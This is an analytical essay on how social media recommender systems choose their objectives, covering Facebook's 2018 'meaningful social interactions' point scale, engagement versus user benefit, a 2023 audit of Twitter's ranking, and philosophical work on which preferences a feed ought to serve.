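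False news is harder to detect, since checking a video may mean finding and phoning a witness. Facebook's models therefore mostly detect websites and users with a bad record, or near-copies of items already debunked. The labels came from professional fact-checkers and users who flagged posts. A company can spend years building such a measure and then stop applying it with one instruction. Platformer's *Meta just flipped the switch that prevents misinformation from spreading* reports that in January 2025, when Meta announced the end of its fact-checking partnerships, it also told its ranking teams to stop penalizing misinformation.

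Labels can also mark something good. For example, researchers have labelled posts with the basic human values in the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory. For a news recommender, Stray and colleagues imagine asking raters whether a set of articles includes constructive contributions from several perspectives. The raters' understanding of "constructive" matters a great deal, because a classifier trained on their labels will apply it to millions of items they never saw. Classifiers can also mislabel posts, and those for hateful or harassing language can do so in ways that are biased by race and gender.

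The 2021 paper's main criticism of values engineering is that it is reactive. Teams fix one problem at a time, often after it has spread, and each fix takes months or years. Problems that designers and their friends notice get attention first. A fix can also create a new problem that is harder to measure. For example, a company that optimizes for time spent instead of clicks gets less clickbait but perhaps more addiction.

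### Facebook's "meaningful social interactions"

The same paper lists a change at Facebook as one attempt to promote a positive value, and notes that the company had published nothing about the outcome. Leaked internal documents have since revealed some of the results.

In January 2018 Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, announced that the News Feed would encourage people to interact with friends and family and spend less time passively watching videos and reading articles. He said the aim was to strengthen bonds between users and improve their well-being, and that he expected time on Facebook to fall. Hagey and Horwitz (2021), in *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place*, found a second motive in internal documents. Likes, comments and reshares had declined through 2017, people were posting less about their own lives, and staff feared that users might eventually leave.

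Facebook set the first weights in little over a month. According to Metz, in *Likes, anger emojis and RSVPs*, it surveyed more than 69,000 people in five countries about the feedback they found meaningful to give and receive. It also ran experiments that gave some posts extra likes or comments, and used the results to predict how many more original posts people would write. It derived a scale for the first half of 2018 from the survey and the experiments.

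| Interaction with a post | Points |
|---|---|
| Like | 1 |
| Reaction emoji, or reshare without added text | 5 |
| RSVP to an event | 15 (30 according to Hagey and Horwitz) |
| "Significant" comment, message or reshare | 30 |

A comment was significant if it contained at least five different tokens, which are roughly words. Facebook then multiplied the points by a number based on how close the two people were, such as 0.5 for members of the same group and 0.3 for strangers. A five-word insult from a stranger could therefore earn a post 30 × 0.3 = 9 points, as much as nine likes at full value. Reactions, including the angry face, earned more than likes because Facebook took them as a sign of greater emotional impact (Nieman Lab, 2021).

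The survey had shown that people cared more about whom they interacted with than about the kind of interaction, and the multipliers reflect this. However, a plain reshare counted five times as much as a like, even though many respondents placed little value on having their posts reshared. The scale seems to serve the volume of activity at least as much as the meaning people found in it.

The change succeeded by the company's own measures. The fall in comments slowed, and the number of people using Facebook each day mostly improved in tests. Hagey and Horwitz report that time spent fell, but it rose during 2018 according to a later internal note that Metz describes. Posts from close connections were also more trustworthy, and users found them more meaningful than posts from distant acquaintances.

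But in repeated surveys that summer, many users said their feeds had got worse. In the autumn Jonah Peretti, the head of BuzzFeed, complained to Facebook that the publisher's most divisive posts were spreading while its articles on self-care and animals struggled. An internal memo that November found that BuzzFeed links with more negative comments got more clicks, as did links from many other publishers. Data scientists also found that misinformation, toxic posts and violent content were unusually common among reshares. In April 2019 Facebook researchers reported complaints from political parties in several countries. One Polish party's social media team estimated that its posts had gone from half negative to 80% negative because of the change.

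The quality of this evidence varies. BuzzFeed had lost traffic and had an interest in blaming the algorithm, and a political party that attacks its opponents may be glad to blame Facebook for it. The memo on comments shows only a correlation. The strongest evidence comes from early tests of a fix. Facebook's formula included a term called "downstream MSI" (meaningful social interactions), which favored posts likely to draw comments or shares as they passed down a chain of reshares. Reducing this term for posts on civic and health topics reduced the spread of false content, and Facebook made the change for those topics in spring 2020.

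The team responsible wanted to go further. *Big Levers Ranking Experiment*, an internal note, describes a month-long test, mostly in countries at risk of violence, that compared removing the downstream term for shares with two limits on reshares. The team's leader, Anna Stepanov, also proposed extending the civic and health repair more broadly. By her account, Zuckerberg replied that Facebook wouldn't launch it "if there was a material tradeoff with MSI impact". Facebook had meant MSI to represent users' well-being, but it could now reject a correction to MSI for lowering it materially.

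Facebook later cut the points for an angry reaction to 1.5 and then, in 2020, to zero, after staff discussed with the communications department whether zero or 0.5 would be easier to defend in public. It also planned to stop counting single-character comments. *Here's What the Facebook Papers Say About the Ranking Algorithms* (Cameron, Wodinsky and DeGeurin) lists further documents about excluding bullying and engagement bait from the metric.

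In August 2021, Facebook announced that it was expanding tests that gave predicted comments and shares less weight in the scores of political posts. It dropped them from those scores the same year. Lars Backstrom, a vice president of engineering, said that for sensitive topics like politics, the downsides of relying on engagement outweighed the benefits. Facebook has made many other changes that push down news and civic posts. *Changes to the Facebook Algorithm Decreased News Visibility Between 2021-2024* (2025) recounts critics' worries that people who see less news will know less and be easier to mislead. A change meant to promote civility can therefore work against keeping people well informed.

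Facebook disputed much of the criticism. A spokeswoman told CNN that the 2018 change was no "sea change", since the feed had counted likes, comments and shares before, and that the company had tested several versions. Backstrom said that Facebook has a team to track down abuses because people will find ways to exploit any optimization. In an internal memo, Facebook argued that polarization in the United States began rising decades before social media, and that it has fallen in some other countries where social media is popular. The memo's argument is a fair answer to anyone who blames the ranking change for America's divisions, and it fits the 2020 election experiment, in which a chronological feed made no difference to affective polarization. It is a much weaker answer to the complaint that the points rewarded hostile posts, which could be true even if nobody's political feelings changed.

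### Wrong value, poor measure, or degraded measure

A metric can backfire for three different reasons. The company may have chosen the wrong value, so that even a perfect measure of it would produce a bad feed. It may have chosen a good value but measured it badly. Or it may have started with a fairly good measure that got worse because people learned what it rewards. This last problem is known as Goodhart's law, and Stray and colleagues illustrate it with school tests, which become a worse measure of learning once teachers start teaching to the test.

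Facebook's case has elements of all three. Interaction with friends and family was probably the wrong value for some users. Ethan Zuckerman, a media scholar interviewed by Metz, said that people in Myanmar used Facebook more as a news service than as a personal network. Even a perfect count of warm exchanges between friends would not have served them. If the real aim was to stop the decline in activity, a more general objection applies to the choice of value.

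Even where closer bonds were a good aim, the points measured them poorly. Five words of condolence earned the same as five words of abuse, and would have done so even if no publisher or party had changed its behavior. The same symbol also meant different things in different places. According to an internal note, people in Myanmar take a "haha" on a serious post as an insult.

For example, if the Polish party's own estimate is right, its staff changed what they posted because of what the feed rewarded, so a given number of comments became a worse sign of a good conversation than it had been in 2017.

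Facebook could have separated the last two failures by ranking posts from 2017, when nobody outside knew about the new points, by those points and asking users to rate the resulting feed. Low ratings would have shown that the measure was poor from the start. High ratings for that feed and low ratings for one made the same way from 2019 posts would have pointed to publishers adapting, though other things also changed in those two years. The surveys from the summer of 2018 can't separate the two failures, because publishers had already had months to adjust.

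The distinction matters because each problem needs a different repair. Better labels or a finer scale can improve a poor measure. A measure that degrades needs continual checking against something people can't easily game, and perhaps less weight where they have most to gain from gaming it, as in politics. Neither approach helps with a wrong value, which somebody has to give up or replace. Setting the weight of the angry-face reaction to zero only partly repaired the measure, because an angry reader could still raise a post's score with a five-word comment.

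## Accuracy and engagement as objectives

Facebook could award points for comments only because its models could predict who would comment on what. Much research on recommender systems treats predictive accuracy, which is how closely a system's predictions match recorded behaviour or ratings, as the objective itself. Researchers can compute it from old logs without asking anyone what a good feed would look like, so it is easy to measure and seems to avoid disputes about values.

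### Precision at k and NDCG

Precision at k is the share of the first k items on a list that are relevant, where "relevant" means whatever the labels record, usually a click. It ignores the order of those k items. Normalized discounted cumulative gain (NDCG) takes order into account by giving less credit to relevant items further down the list. It starts from a sum:

DCG = r₁ / log₂(2) + r₂ / log₂(3) + … + rₖ / log₂(k + 1)

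Here r₁ is the label of the item in first place, for instance 1 if the user clicked on it and 0 if she didn't. An item labelled 1 adds 1 to the sum in first place, 0.63 in second and 0.50 in third. The NDCG is this sum divided by the highest sum any ordering of the same items could reach, so a perfect ordering scores 1.

Suppose a news app shows a reader three stories and logs her clicks. Researchers then have her read all three and ask which were worth her time.

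| Place | Story | Credit for this place | Clicked | Worth her time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Celebrity quarrel | 1.00 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | Guide to the new local tax | 0.63 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | Match report | 0.50 | 1 | 1 |

With clicks as labels, the sum is 1.00 + 0.50 = 1.50. The best ordering would put the two clicked stories first and reach 1.63, so the NDCG is 1.50 / 1.63, or about 0.92. With her answers as labels, the sum is 0.63 + 0.50 = 1.13 and the NDCG is about 0.69. Precision at 3 is the same for both sets of labels, since two of the three stories are relevant either way.

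Moving the quarrel to the bottom of the list would raise the NDCG to 1 if it were computed from the user's answers but lower it to 0.69 if it were computed from her clicks, so a team that judged the change by clicks would reject it.

A team with enough survey answers could compute NDCG from those instead of clicks. But Uğurel and Yabe (2026), in *Towards welfare-oriented recommendations in activity-travel behavior*, observe that the usual way of evaluating recommenders treats behaviour as the ground truth for satisfaction. Accuracy measures how well a system predicts its target, but not whether that target is worth predicting.

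In *Functional Misalignment in Human-AI Interactions on Digital Platforms*, Lerman (2026) argues that optimising for accuracy also affects which behaviour a system learns from. Quick emotional reactions are more frequent than considered judgments and more alike from person to person, so they are easier to predict, and a model trained for accuracy will rely on them. Lerman bases this argument on psychological theory and earlier studies rather than a new measurement, so the size of the effect remains uncertain.

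Predictions can also help cause what they predict. In the MusicLab experiment, which Lerman recounts, participants evaluated songs by unknown artists on a list ordered by earlier downloads. Songs that took an early lead drew more attention, a few came to dominate, and the winners varied widely between groups that started under identical conditions. The songs' quality, measured in a control group, did not predict their popularity well. A recommender that predicted the top song would get the most downloads would often have been right, partly because the song's position on the list attracted downloads.

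Besides accuracy, researchers measure diversity (how much the items on a list differ from one another), novelty (how unfamiliar they are to the user) and serendipity (how far they are both unexpected and welcome). A list of five reports of the same match may have perfect precision but almost no diversity. Engineers can correct this in the final adjustment, but somebody still has to decide how much accuracy to give up for diversity. If a surprise counts as welcome when the user clicks on it, serendipity has the same problem with its labels as NDCG.

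These measures also assume that the system should recommend something. Uğurel and Yabe describe a diner who follows a recommendation to a popular restaurant across town, sits in traffic, and leaves wishing she had gone to a café nearby. They define the net utility of an outing as the benefit of the activity minus the cost of getting there, plus a random term. Their system makes a recommendation only if the probability that net utility is at least zero reaches a set threshold. An alternative rule compares the outing with the best one available and withholds the recommendation if the user would probably lose too much by following it. They tested both rules only on simulated travellers. Reading a feed also takes time that the user could spend elsewhere, and clicks don't measure that loss.

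### The argument for engagement

Large platforms use predicted clicks and comments for more than measuring accuracy, because they rank mainly by them. There is a practical reason for this. As *Designing social media content recommendation algorithms for societal good* points out, a broad goal such as keeping users entertained is no help in deciding which post to show to whom at a given moment. Predicted engagement gives every post a number. There is also an argument that ranking this way is good for users, which has three premises:

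1. People's choices reveal their preferences, so a user who engages with an item wanted it.
2. Engagement predicts retention, so a feed that people engage with more will bring them back more often.
3. Retention shows benefit, because people don't keep returning to a service that does them no good.

These premises support engagement as an objective in two separate ways. First, if choices reveal preferences, and people generally benefit from getting what they prefer, engagement is good evidence of benefit even without data on retention. Second, if engagement predicts retention and retention indicates benefit, it doesn't matter much whether each click was wise. A user may waste ten minutes on a silly video and still be right, on the whole, to open the app every evening. A critic who shows only that people click on things they regret has therefore answered only the first argument.

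### Whether choices reveal preferences

A revealed preference is one inferred from what a person does. Economists have traditionally trusted revealed preferences more than stated ones, because people can state a preference without having to act on it and may tell an interviewer what they think she wants to hear.

In *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) use a bowl of potato chips at a party to illustrate the difficulty. A guest has eaten nearly all the chips without noticing. The host might conclude that she loves them and refill the bowl, when she hopes he will move it. If the bowl had held salad, refilling it would probably have been right.

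Cunningham and colleagues quote Mark Zuckerberg's 2018 observation that people engage more with posts close to the limit of what Facebook allows, even when they say afterwards that they don't like them. They also cite a study of Facebook and Twitter in which users shared posts about the opposing political side about twice as often as posts about their own.

A simpler reason choices can mislead is that people often lack information when they make them. A reader can't judge a medical claim on the spot as she can a joke, so her click shows only that the claim looked interesting. In 2019 Facebook found that people outside the United States, mainly in Kosovo and Macedonia, ran many of the most popular American pages and groups for African Americans, Christians and Native Americans. They mainly copied material that had already drawn a lot of engagement. Users chose to follow these pages, but many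 might have chosen differently if they had known who ran them.

### A model of users with inconsistent preferences

Kleinberg and colleagues turn the example of the chips into a mathematical model. In the model, the platform's only objective is to make users happy, so greed does not explain its failures. However, the platform can observe only what users do.

In the model, a user goes through a stream of items one at a time, and two sides of her respond to each item. Her reflective side, called system 2, gets an average value of v̄ from an item and gives up W, the value of whatever else she could be doing. After each item, system 2 still wants more with probability q. Otherwise, further items are worth nothing to it. On average, system 2 therefore wants 1 / (1 − q) items.

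Her impulsive side, system 1, reacts faster. With probability p, an item appeals to system 1 and she goes on to the next one without considering whether to stop. Kleinberg and colleagues call p the "moreishness" of the content. After system 2 has had enough, she consumes another p / (1 − p) items on average before she gets a chance to leave, and each of these costs her W. This gives two formulas:

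expected session length = 1 / (1 − q) + p / (1 − p)

expected net benefit = (v̄ − W) / (1 − q) − pW / (1 − p)

System 2 also decides whether to open the app, using a roughly accurate estimate of what a visit will bring. If the expected net benefit is negative, the user stays away.

Suppose W = 1, v̄ = 1.6 and q = 0.8. The user wants five items on average and gains 0.6 from each, for a total of 3. The platform then makes its content more moreish and changes nothing else.

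| Moreishness (p) | Expected session length | Expected net benefit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 3 |
| 0.50 | 6 | 2 |
| 0.67 | 7 | 1 |
| 0.75 | 8 | 0 |
| 0.80 | 0 (she stays away) | 0 |

Engagement rises from 5 to 8 while her net benefit falls from 3 to 0. With slightly more moreishness, a visit would leave her worse off, so she quits. This baffles the platform, because its most engaged user has suddenly deleted her account. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that whenever only moreishness varies, the content that maximizes engagement leaves the user with a net benefit of exactly zero.

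The platform can't tell from average session length alone why users are staying longer. A rise from 5 items to 6 could come from moreishness of 0.50, which lowers the benefit to 2. It could also come from content that holds the user's real interest for longer, with p still at 0 and q up from 0.80 to 0.83, which raises the benefit to 3.6.

Moreishness can benefit the user, because gripping items are often more enjoyable. Suppose v̄ rises with moreishness, so that v̄ = 1.6 + 0.8p. The net benefit then rises from 3 at p = 0 to a peak of 4 at p = 0.50, where an average session has six items, one of them unwanted. After that it falls, reaching zero at p ≈ 0.87, where sessions average 11.5 items. Maximizing engagement therefore helps the user up to the peak but harms her beyond it. A platform that tried to eliminate unwanted use would also serve her less well than one that tolerated a little.

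Engagement can be a poor measure of benefit even when impulse plays no part. Suppose someone wants to fix a tap. Two clear videos worth 3 each give her a net benefit of 2 × (3 − 1) = 4. Ten rambling ones worth 1.2 each produce five times the engagement but a net benefit of only 10 × (1.2 − 1) = 2. Kleinberg and colleagues show that in their model, every conflict between engagement and benefit involves content that either is more moreish or holds people longer and is worth less per item.

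The model simplifies by assuming that all items come from the same unchanging mix and that past consumption doesn't alter what the user wants later, whereas in formal models of addiction it does. It also treats system 2's preferences as the real ones. This choice between conflicting preferences needs its own defence, which philosophers have looked for in second-order preferences (preferences about which preferences to act on). The model does show that a company with the best intentions can make its users worse off by trusting their behaviour.

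Engagement is easier to defend as an objective if users can train the feed by ignoring what they don't want more of. *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (2025) examines how much foresight this takes. In its model, the user decides whether to engage with an item, but impulse determines how long she stays. She gives less weight to future rewards the further away they are. If she cares little about next week's feed, she has little reason to skip a tempting video tonight, even if watching it will lead the system to recommend many more like it.

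### The 2023 audit of Twitter

To find out whether this happens on a real platform, researchers have to separate what users deliberately choose from what they merely react to. A link between anger and engagement isn't enough evidence, because some people follow angry accounts on purpose. Comparing the feed with a chronological one accounts for whom users follow, but a difference between the two might only mean that users prefer the angrier posts from those accounts.

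Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025), in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, asked Twitter users about individual tweets. In February 2023 they recruited 806 adults in the United States who used Twitter at least a few times a week and followed at least 50 accounts. A browser extension hid the page while it collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's ranking would have shown each person. The researchers also fetched the ten most recent tweets from the accounts that the person followed. Participants then saw both sets mixed in random order, without advertisements. For each tweet, they rated the author's emotions and their own, and said whether they wanted to be shown tweets like it. If they considered a tweet political, they also rated its leaning and its hostility to the other side, and said how it made them feel about each side.

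The researchers registered their hypotheses and analysis in advance. The table gives the differences between the ranked and chronological tweets in standard deviations. By a common rule of thumb, 0.2 is a small difference and 0.5 a medium one.

| Outcome | Ranked compared with chronological |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed by the author, all tweets | +0.47 |
| Anger expressed by the author, political tweets | +0.75 |
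| Anger felt by the reader, all tweets | +0.27 |
| Happiness felt by the reader, all tweets | +0.12 |
| Partisanship of the tweet | +0.24 |
| Hostility to the other political side | +0.24 |
| Reader's feelings about the other side | −0.17 |
| Reader's feelings about their own side | +0.08 |
| Reader wants such tweets, all tweets | +0.06 |
| Reader wants such tweets, political tweets | −0.18 |

Milli and colleagues had expected readers of the ranked tweets to feel happier and less angry, sad or anxious, because platforms test their rankings for retention. Readers did feel happier, but they also felt angrier, sadder and more anxious. The result on political tweets bears most directly on revealed preferences. Twitter's own experiments had shown that people spend more time on the site with the ranked feed, yet users in the audit were less likely to want the political tweets it selected than those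 in the chronological feed. Across all tweets, they slightly preferred the ranked selection, so the audit doesn't show that ranking by engagement fails users in general.

The researchers then simulated an alternative timeline. They gave each of the roughly twenty tweets 1 point if the user wanted such tweets, 0 if she was indifferent and −1 if she didn't want them, and kept the ten with the most points. This timeline was happier and less angry, sad and anxious than Twitter's. It was also less partisan and hostile, but mainly because it contained fewer tweets from the user's political opponents and fewer attacks on her own side. Attacks on the other side were about as common as in Twitter's timeline. The alternative timeline's effect on how readers felt about the two sides did not differ significantly from that of Twitter's.

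A small change avoided much of this drawback. When several tweets had the same number of points, the researchers put the less hostile ones first instead of breaking ties at random. The resulting timeline greatly reduced hostility without showing users more tweets from their own side. The pool of tweets was also very small, and Twitter's ranking had selected about half of it. Users might welcome civil tweets from their opponents if there were more of them to choose from.

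The audit has other limits. The participants were younger and more Democratic than Twitter users in a 2020 national survey. They rated every tweet, whereas people skip many when scrolling. Rating about twenty tweets in a row may also have tired the participants, and their ratings capture immediate reactions, which may not last. As a check, the researchers had the language model GPT-4 judge the tweets' emotions and politics, and using its labels gave similar results.

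### What X has disclosed, and which actions reveal values

Outsiders learned more about the ranking soon after the audit. According to Milli and colleagues, Twitter's algorithm in April 2023 predicted ten types of engagement, such as retweeting, replying, watching an embedded video and lingering on a tweet for at least two minutes. Code the company published that year gave a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a predicted like. At that ratio, a 2% chance of a reply adds as much to a post's score as a 54% chance of a like. The company, now called X, published newer code in January 2026.

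Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026), in *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, give a reason to worry about the weight on replies. In the autumn of 2024 they collected the feeds of 715 US users of X, used a language model to label the posts with the 19 basic human values in Schwartz's theory, and compared these with the values that the users said they held. They measured the match with a rank correlation, which is 1 if two lists have the same order and −1 if one reverses the other. Users followed accounts whose posts matched their own values fairly well, with an average correlation of 0.30. The For You algorithm then favoured the posts from those accounts that matched less, and the values it promoted had an average correlation of −0.15 with the users' own.

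The users' own actions may explain why. The values in posts that people reposted or liked correlated with their own values (0.22 to 0.41). For replies, the correlation was slightly negative among Democrats (−0.07) and close to zero among Republicans (0.06). People often reply to object, so an algorithm that counts those replies as a sign of interest will show them more posts they disagree with.

Epstein and colleagues say that this mechanism still needs a causal test. Their data on individual actions come from only 149 people, and the weight of 27 comes from code published more than a year before they collected the feeds. The misalignment was much stronger among Democrats than among Republicans, and in a second study the correlation for Republicans was slightly positive. But if the explanation is right, the first premise is true of some actions and false of others, since a repost reveals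 a good deal about what a person values and an angry reply reveals very little. Much of the misalignment would then come from the weights rather than from the use of behaviour itself.

### Whether engagement predicts retention

People return more often to a feed ranked by engagement than to a chronological one. Several companies at the workshop organized by Cunningham and colleagues had kept some users on chronological feeds for months or years, and those users spent less time and returned less often throughout. When Facebook tested a partly chronological feed in 2018, time spent was down by 3% after ten days and still falling when the test ended. As in the 2020 comparison, though, quality terms in the ranking may account for some of the difference.

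In 2012 YouTube, which already ranked videos by engagement, tried to increase it by ranking for a combination of clicks and watch time instead of clicks alone. The company reported that clicks fell at first but retention rose in the long run. But watch time is still a form of engagement, and ranking for it would favour ten rambling videos about a tap over two clear ones.

YouTube's later demotion of tabloid-style videos fits the same pattern, as it reduced watch time for some weeks and then increased it. So does a Facebook experiment that removed some quality terms from the ranking for a random group of users. Removing the terms against clickbait and against pages that exist mainly to show advertisements had the biggest effects. After a month, these users were more active by most measures and saw about 0.4% more posts. After two years, they were less active than other users. Cunningham and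 colleagues take these results from interviews, leaked documents and books about the companies, and they don't give the size of the two-year decline. The reversal matters more here than the size of the decline, because a normal launch test would have missed it.

This decline is roughly what the model of inconsistent preferences predicts. Each user in the model quits abruptly, but users differ in how much they will tolerate, so a large group would shrink gradually. Other explanations are possible, such as users slowly learning to distrust the headlines.

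Companies have responded by looking for kinds of engagement that better predict retention. Participants in the workshop generally thought that actions requiring effort or intention, such as writing a long comment or bookmarking an item, were worth more than passive ones. *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning* (2026) describes how Pinterest, a site for collecting pictures and ideas, tries to do this. Its system credits a recommendation with later engagement in the same session, giving less credit for more distant engagement. It also treats it as a bad sign when a user opens a picture and closes it almost at once. The cut-off differs between groups of users, because the chance of a further action rises sharply after about one second for the site's core users and after half a second for others. Pinterest has also observed that long-term retention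 depends on people finding new uses for the site, not only on their seeing more of what they already like.

Ranking a feed by engagement retains users better than not ranking it, but a company can't assume that more engagement always means better retention. Even a company that cares only about retention, and not about its users' welfare, therefore has reason to limit clickbait.

### Whether retention shows benefit

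Retention seems to be better evidence of benefit than a click, because a person deciding whether to open an app isn't yet under the influence of its first video. The model of Kleinberg and colleagues supports this up to a point. Since system 2 decides whether to visit, a visit shows that the user expects to gain something, or at least not to lose, but it doesn't show how much she expects to gain. In the table above, the user returns whether her net benefit is 3 or 0, so a company that tracked only her return visits wouldn't detect a fall in her benefit until she left.

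Real users may not even have this protection. Many people open an app out of habit or because of a notification, so system 1 also influences whether they visit. Whether they return also depends on the alternatives. If a school's parents organize everything in one Facebook group, a mother who dislikes Facebook will keep using it, and her visits show that being left out would be worse. Kleinberg and colleagues cite experiments in which people who gave up social media for a time were no less happy than before, and some were happier. That would be surprising if regular use were good evidence of a large benefit.

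In company tests, Facebook's change to "meaningful social interactions" mostly raised the number of daily users. According to Cunningham and colleagues, it also increased the number of people reporting the highest level of satisfaction by 0.5%. But when Facebook surveyed 100,000 people, it found no difference in general well-being between those with the new ranking and a group that had gone without it for six months. Facebook therefore had evidence that the change improved retention, but none that it improved users' lives more broadly. The change may still have helped people, since ranking changes rarely have a detectable effect on such broad measures.

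### What can be said for engagement

A feed ranked by engagement can still be much better for users than one that ignores their behaviour. Uğurel and Yabe cite a large field experiment in which consumers gained substantially from personalized rankings compared with seeing the same bestsellers as everyone else, though some gained much more than others. Behaviour also reveals tastes that people wouldn't think to mention or would be embarrassed to admit. A man who says in a survey that he wants documentaries but watches cookery programmes every night may be weak-willed, or he may have given the answer he thought sounded better.

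Every alternative has drawbacks. Survey answers are scarce, and the timeline built from stated preferences in the Twitter audit gave users a more one-sided view of politics. Most large platforms already give quality substantial weight and say they accept some loss of engagement for it, at least in the short run, so critics sometimes attack a formula that few companies use.

Kleinberg and colleagues also prove that if none of the available content is very moreish and all of it has roughly the same value per item, the content that maximizes engagement gives users nearly the greatest benefit they could get. A library's audiobook catalogue may come close to meeting these conditions, but an endless feed of short videos and political quarrels probably doesn't.

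Engagement thus deserves more weight in some contexts than in others. Participants in the workshop reported that engagement and quality conflicted particularly strongly for posts about politics and health, and two platforms besides Facebook said they ranked such posts differently. For content in general, Kleinberg and colleagues suggest asking a sample of users after a session how they feel about the time they spent, and comparing their answers with the length of the session. If satisfaction keeps rising with length, the platform can rely on engagement fairly safely. If it rises and then falls, the content is probably valuable but hard to stop consuming, and the platform could help people stop sooner, for instance by putting break reminders in the feed.

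## What it means for a user to endorse what they are shown

Some designers ask users after a session how they feel about the time they spent, and give the answer more weight than clicks. But users also make that judgment at a single moment, when they may be tired, ashamed, or eager to please whoever is asking. Designers who rely on it need to know what kind of approval it expresses, because people can approve of a feed in one way and object to it in another.

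### Five attitudes to the same videos

Suppose a man lies in bed watching videos of street fights. He can have at least five different attitudes to them.

| Attitude | Definition | The man's attitude |
|---|---|---|
| Momentary want | What he is inclined to do right now | He wants to watch the next fight |
| Stated preference | What he reports when asked | He says he wants more science videos |
| Second-order preference | A preference about which preferences to have or act on | He wishes fights didn't tempt him |
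| Informed preference | What he would want if he knew the relevant facts | He would skip the fights if he knew they were staged |
| Value in the thicker sense | A reason he lives by | He tries not to enjoy other people's pain |

Clicks and viewing time mostly reveal momentary wants, and surveys collect stated preferences. The other three are harder to observe.

The idea of second-order preferences comes from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, whose standard example is an addict who wants a drug but wants not to want it. Étienne Brown's *Recommended Selves* (2026) adds the example of a lawyer who chose her career to please her parents and would rather be a painter. She wants to practise law enough to turn up every day, but she doesn't endorse that desire. In Frankfurt's view, people make a desire more truly their own by endorsing it, and someone who acts against the desires she endorses is estranged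 from herself.

A person's informed preferences are the ones they would have if they knew the relevant facts. A man who watches videos of fights may never learn that the fights are staged, so neither his viewing log nor his survey answers will show what he would have preferred if he had known. Some theorists correct preferences for error and bias and call the result "laundered" preferences. Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *Full-Stack Alignment*, object that somebody still has to decide what counts as full information or as a bias, and that preferences can't settle this.

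A value in the thicker sense includes a reason, so it applies to new cases. The man's reluctance to enjoy other people's pain also counts against videos of public humiliation, though no one has surveyed him about them. A designer couldn't learn anything about those videos from a preference for fewer fights.

A user-endorsed value is one the user would stand by, on reflection, as a guide to what he is shown. The man's survey answer and his wish to be less tempted are both evidence of such a value, but either can mislead.

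### Three hard cases

Brown borrows the first case from the philosophers Nick Schuster and Seth Lazar. A reader keeps opening articles about what some 1990s star looks like now, and wishes she were less inclined to. Information would solve part of her problem, since many of these headlines withhold the answer and she wouldn't click if they gave it. But sometimes she knows how little the article will offer and opens it anyway. A designer who served only her informed preferences would then keep showing her clickbait, because she lacks no relevant fact and the only preference against it is her second-order one, the wish to be less inclined to click.

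A reader may say he wants serious news but never read any. He may be giving the answer that sounds best. He may mean it but open the app only at eleven at night, when he has no energy for a report on pensions. Or he may wish to become someone who reads such reports, without wanting to read one on any particular day. A designer could check whether the late hour is the obstacle by offering him a short report at breakfast. If he reads it, the hour was probably the problem. If he ignores it for weeks, his answer was either insincere or a wish too weak to act on. Even from a sincere second-order preference, a preference about what to want, a designer can learn only which way he wants to change, not how much entertainment he would give up. If the feed showed him only serious news, he would probably close the app without reading any.

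A different difficulty arises when the feed itself has formed a user's tastes. Suppose a sixteen-year-old girl has used a video app since she was eleven. She loves make-up tutorials, says so, is glad that she loves them, and would still love them if she knew how the app worked. Her attitudes all agree, but five years of recommendations may have produced every one of them, and asking her what she endorses today cannot reveal whether they did.

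Her taste isn't suspect merely because it came from the feed, since people also get their tastes from parents and friends. How the feed formed her taste seems to matter more. If she saw many kinds of video and kept returning to this one, the recommender did roughly what a good friend does. If the system learned that she watched longer when she felt ugly, and chose tutorials to match, she has grounds for complaint even if she is now content. Brown cites a leaked Facebook strategy document that claimed the company could tell from young people's activity when they felt anxious, stressed or useless.

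### The argument of *Recommended Selves*

Brown argues that current social media recommenders make it harder for people to be themselves. In his account, authenticity has several dimensions. One is volitional alignment, which means acting on desires one endorses, and another is self-understanding. His argument about volitional alignment has four premises, though he leaves the last one implicit:

1. People are true to themselves, in one important sense, when they act on desires that they endorse on reflection.
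2. Social media recommenders choose items mainly on the basis of behaviour, such as clicks, comments and viewing time.
3. Such behaviour is a poor guide to which desires a person endorses.
4. A recommender that can't tell which desires a user endorses will often lead her to act on desires she doesn't.

He concludes that these recommenders work against volitional alignment by design.

One objection to the first premise is that second-order preferences can also come from outside pressure. Suppose a young woman's family has taught her to be ashamed of her attraction to women, and she wishes she didn't want to watch the romances she watches. A feed that hid them would bring her behaviour into line with her second-order preference, but it would hardly make her more herself. Brown can reply that she would lose self-understanding, the other dimension. He recounts how the BBC journalist Ellie House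 realized she was bisexual after Netflix kept suggesting series with lesbian storylines and Spotify offered her a playlist labelled "sapphic". But this reply raises a problem, because the recommendations helped House discover something about herself that she hadn't yet put into words, and a system that showed her only what she asked for might never have done so.

The second premise is broadly true, although ranking formulas also contain quality terms, as Brown acknowledges. Those terms reflect the company's idea of quality, so they help the clickbait reader only where she shares it. Surveys about individual items are a better counterexample, but few users see them.

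For the third premise, Brown draws on the economist Amartya Sen, who raised the doubt about revealed preferences in the 1970s. An onlooker can't tell whether a smoker lighting a cigarette is enjoying a reward or feeling ashamed of having bought another pack. Brown then imagines skipping one video and watching the next for twelve seconds. He may have enjoyed the second video and want more. It may have caught his eye even though he has no preference between the two, or thinks the second video, or both, a waste of time. He may have watched it because he hated it, or stopped scrolling because his spouse was talking to him.

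One viewing can't settle which of these is true, but a long record can rule some of them out. The spouse won't interrupt at the same kind of video every time, so such accidents largely cancel out over hundreds of sessions. Some behaviour also expresses second-order preferences quite directly, such as unfollowing an account or setting a time limit. The study of X's feed found that reposts and likes reveal more about a person's values than replies do. Brown sometimes says that behavioural signals correlate poorly with second-order preferences, and sometimes that nobody can infer such preferences from them. The evidence supports the first, weaker claim, which is most convincing for someone like the clickbait reader, who gives in every time and whose record looks just like that of a person who loves clickbait.

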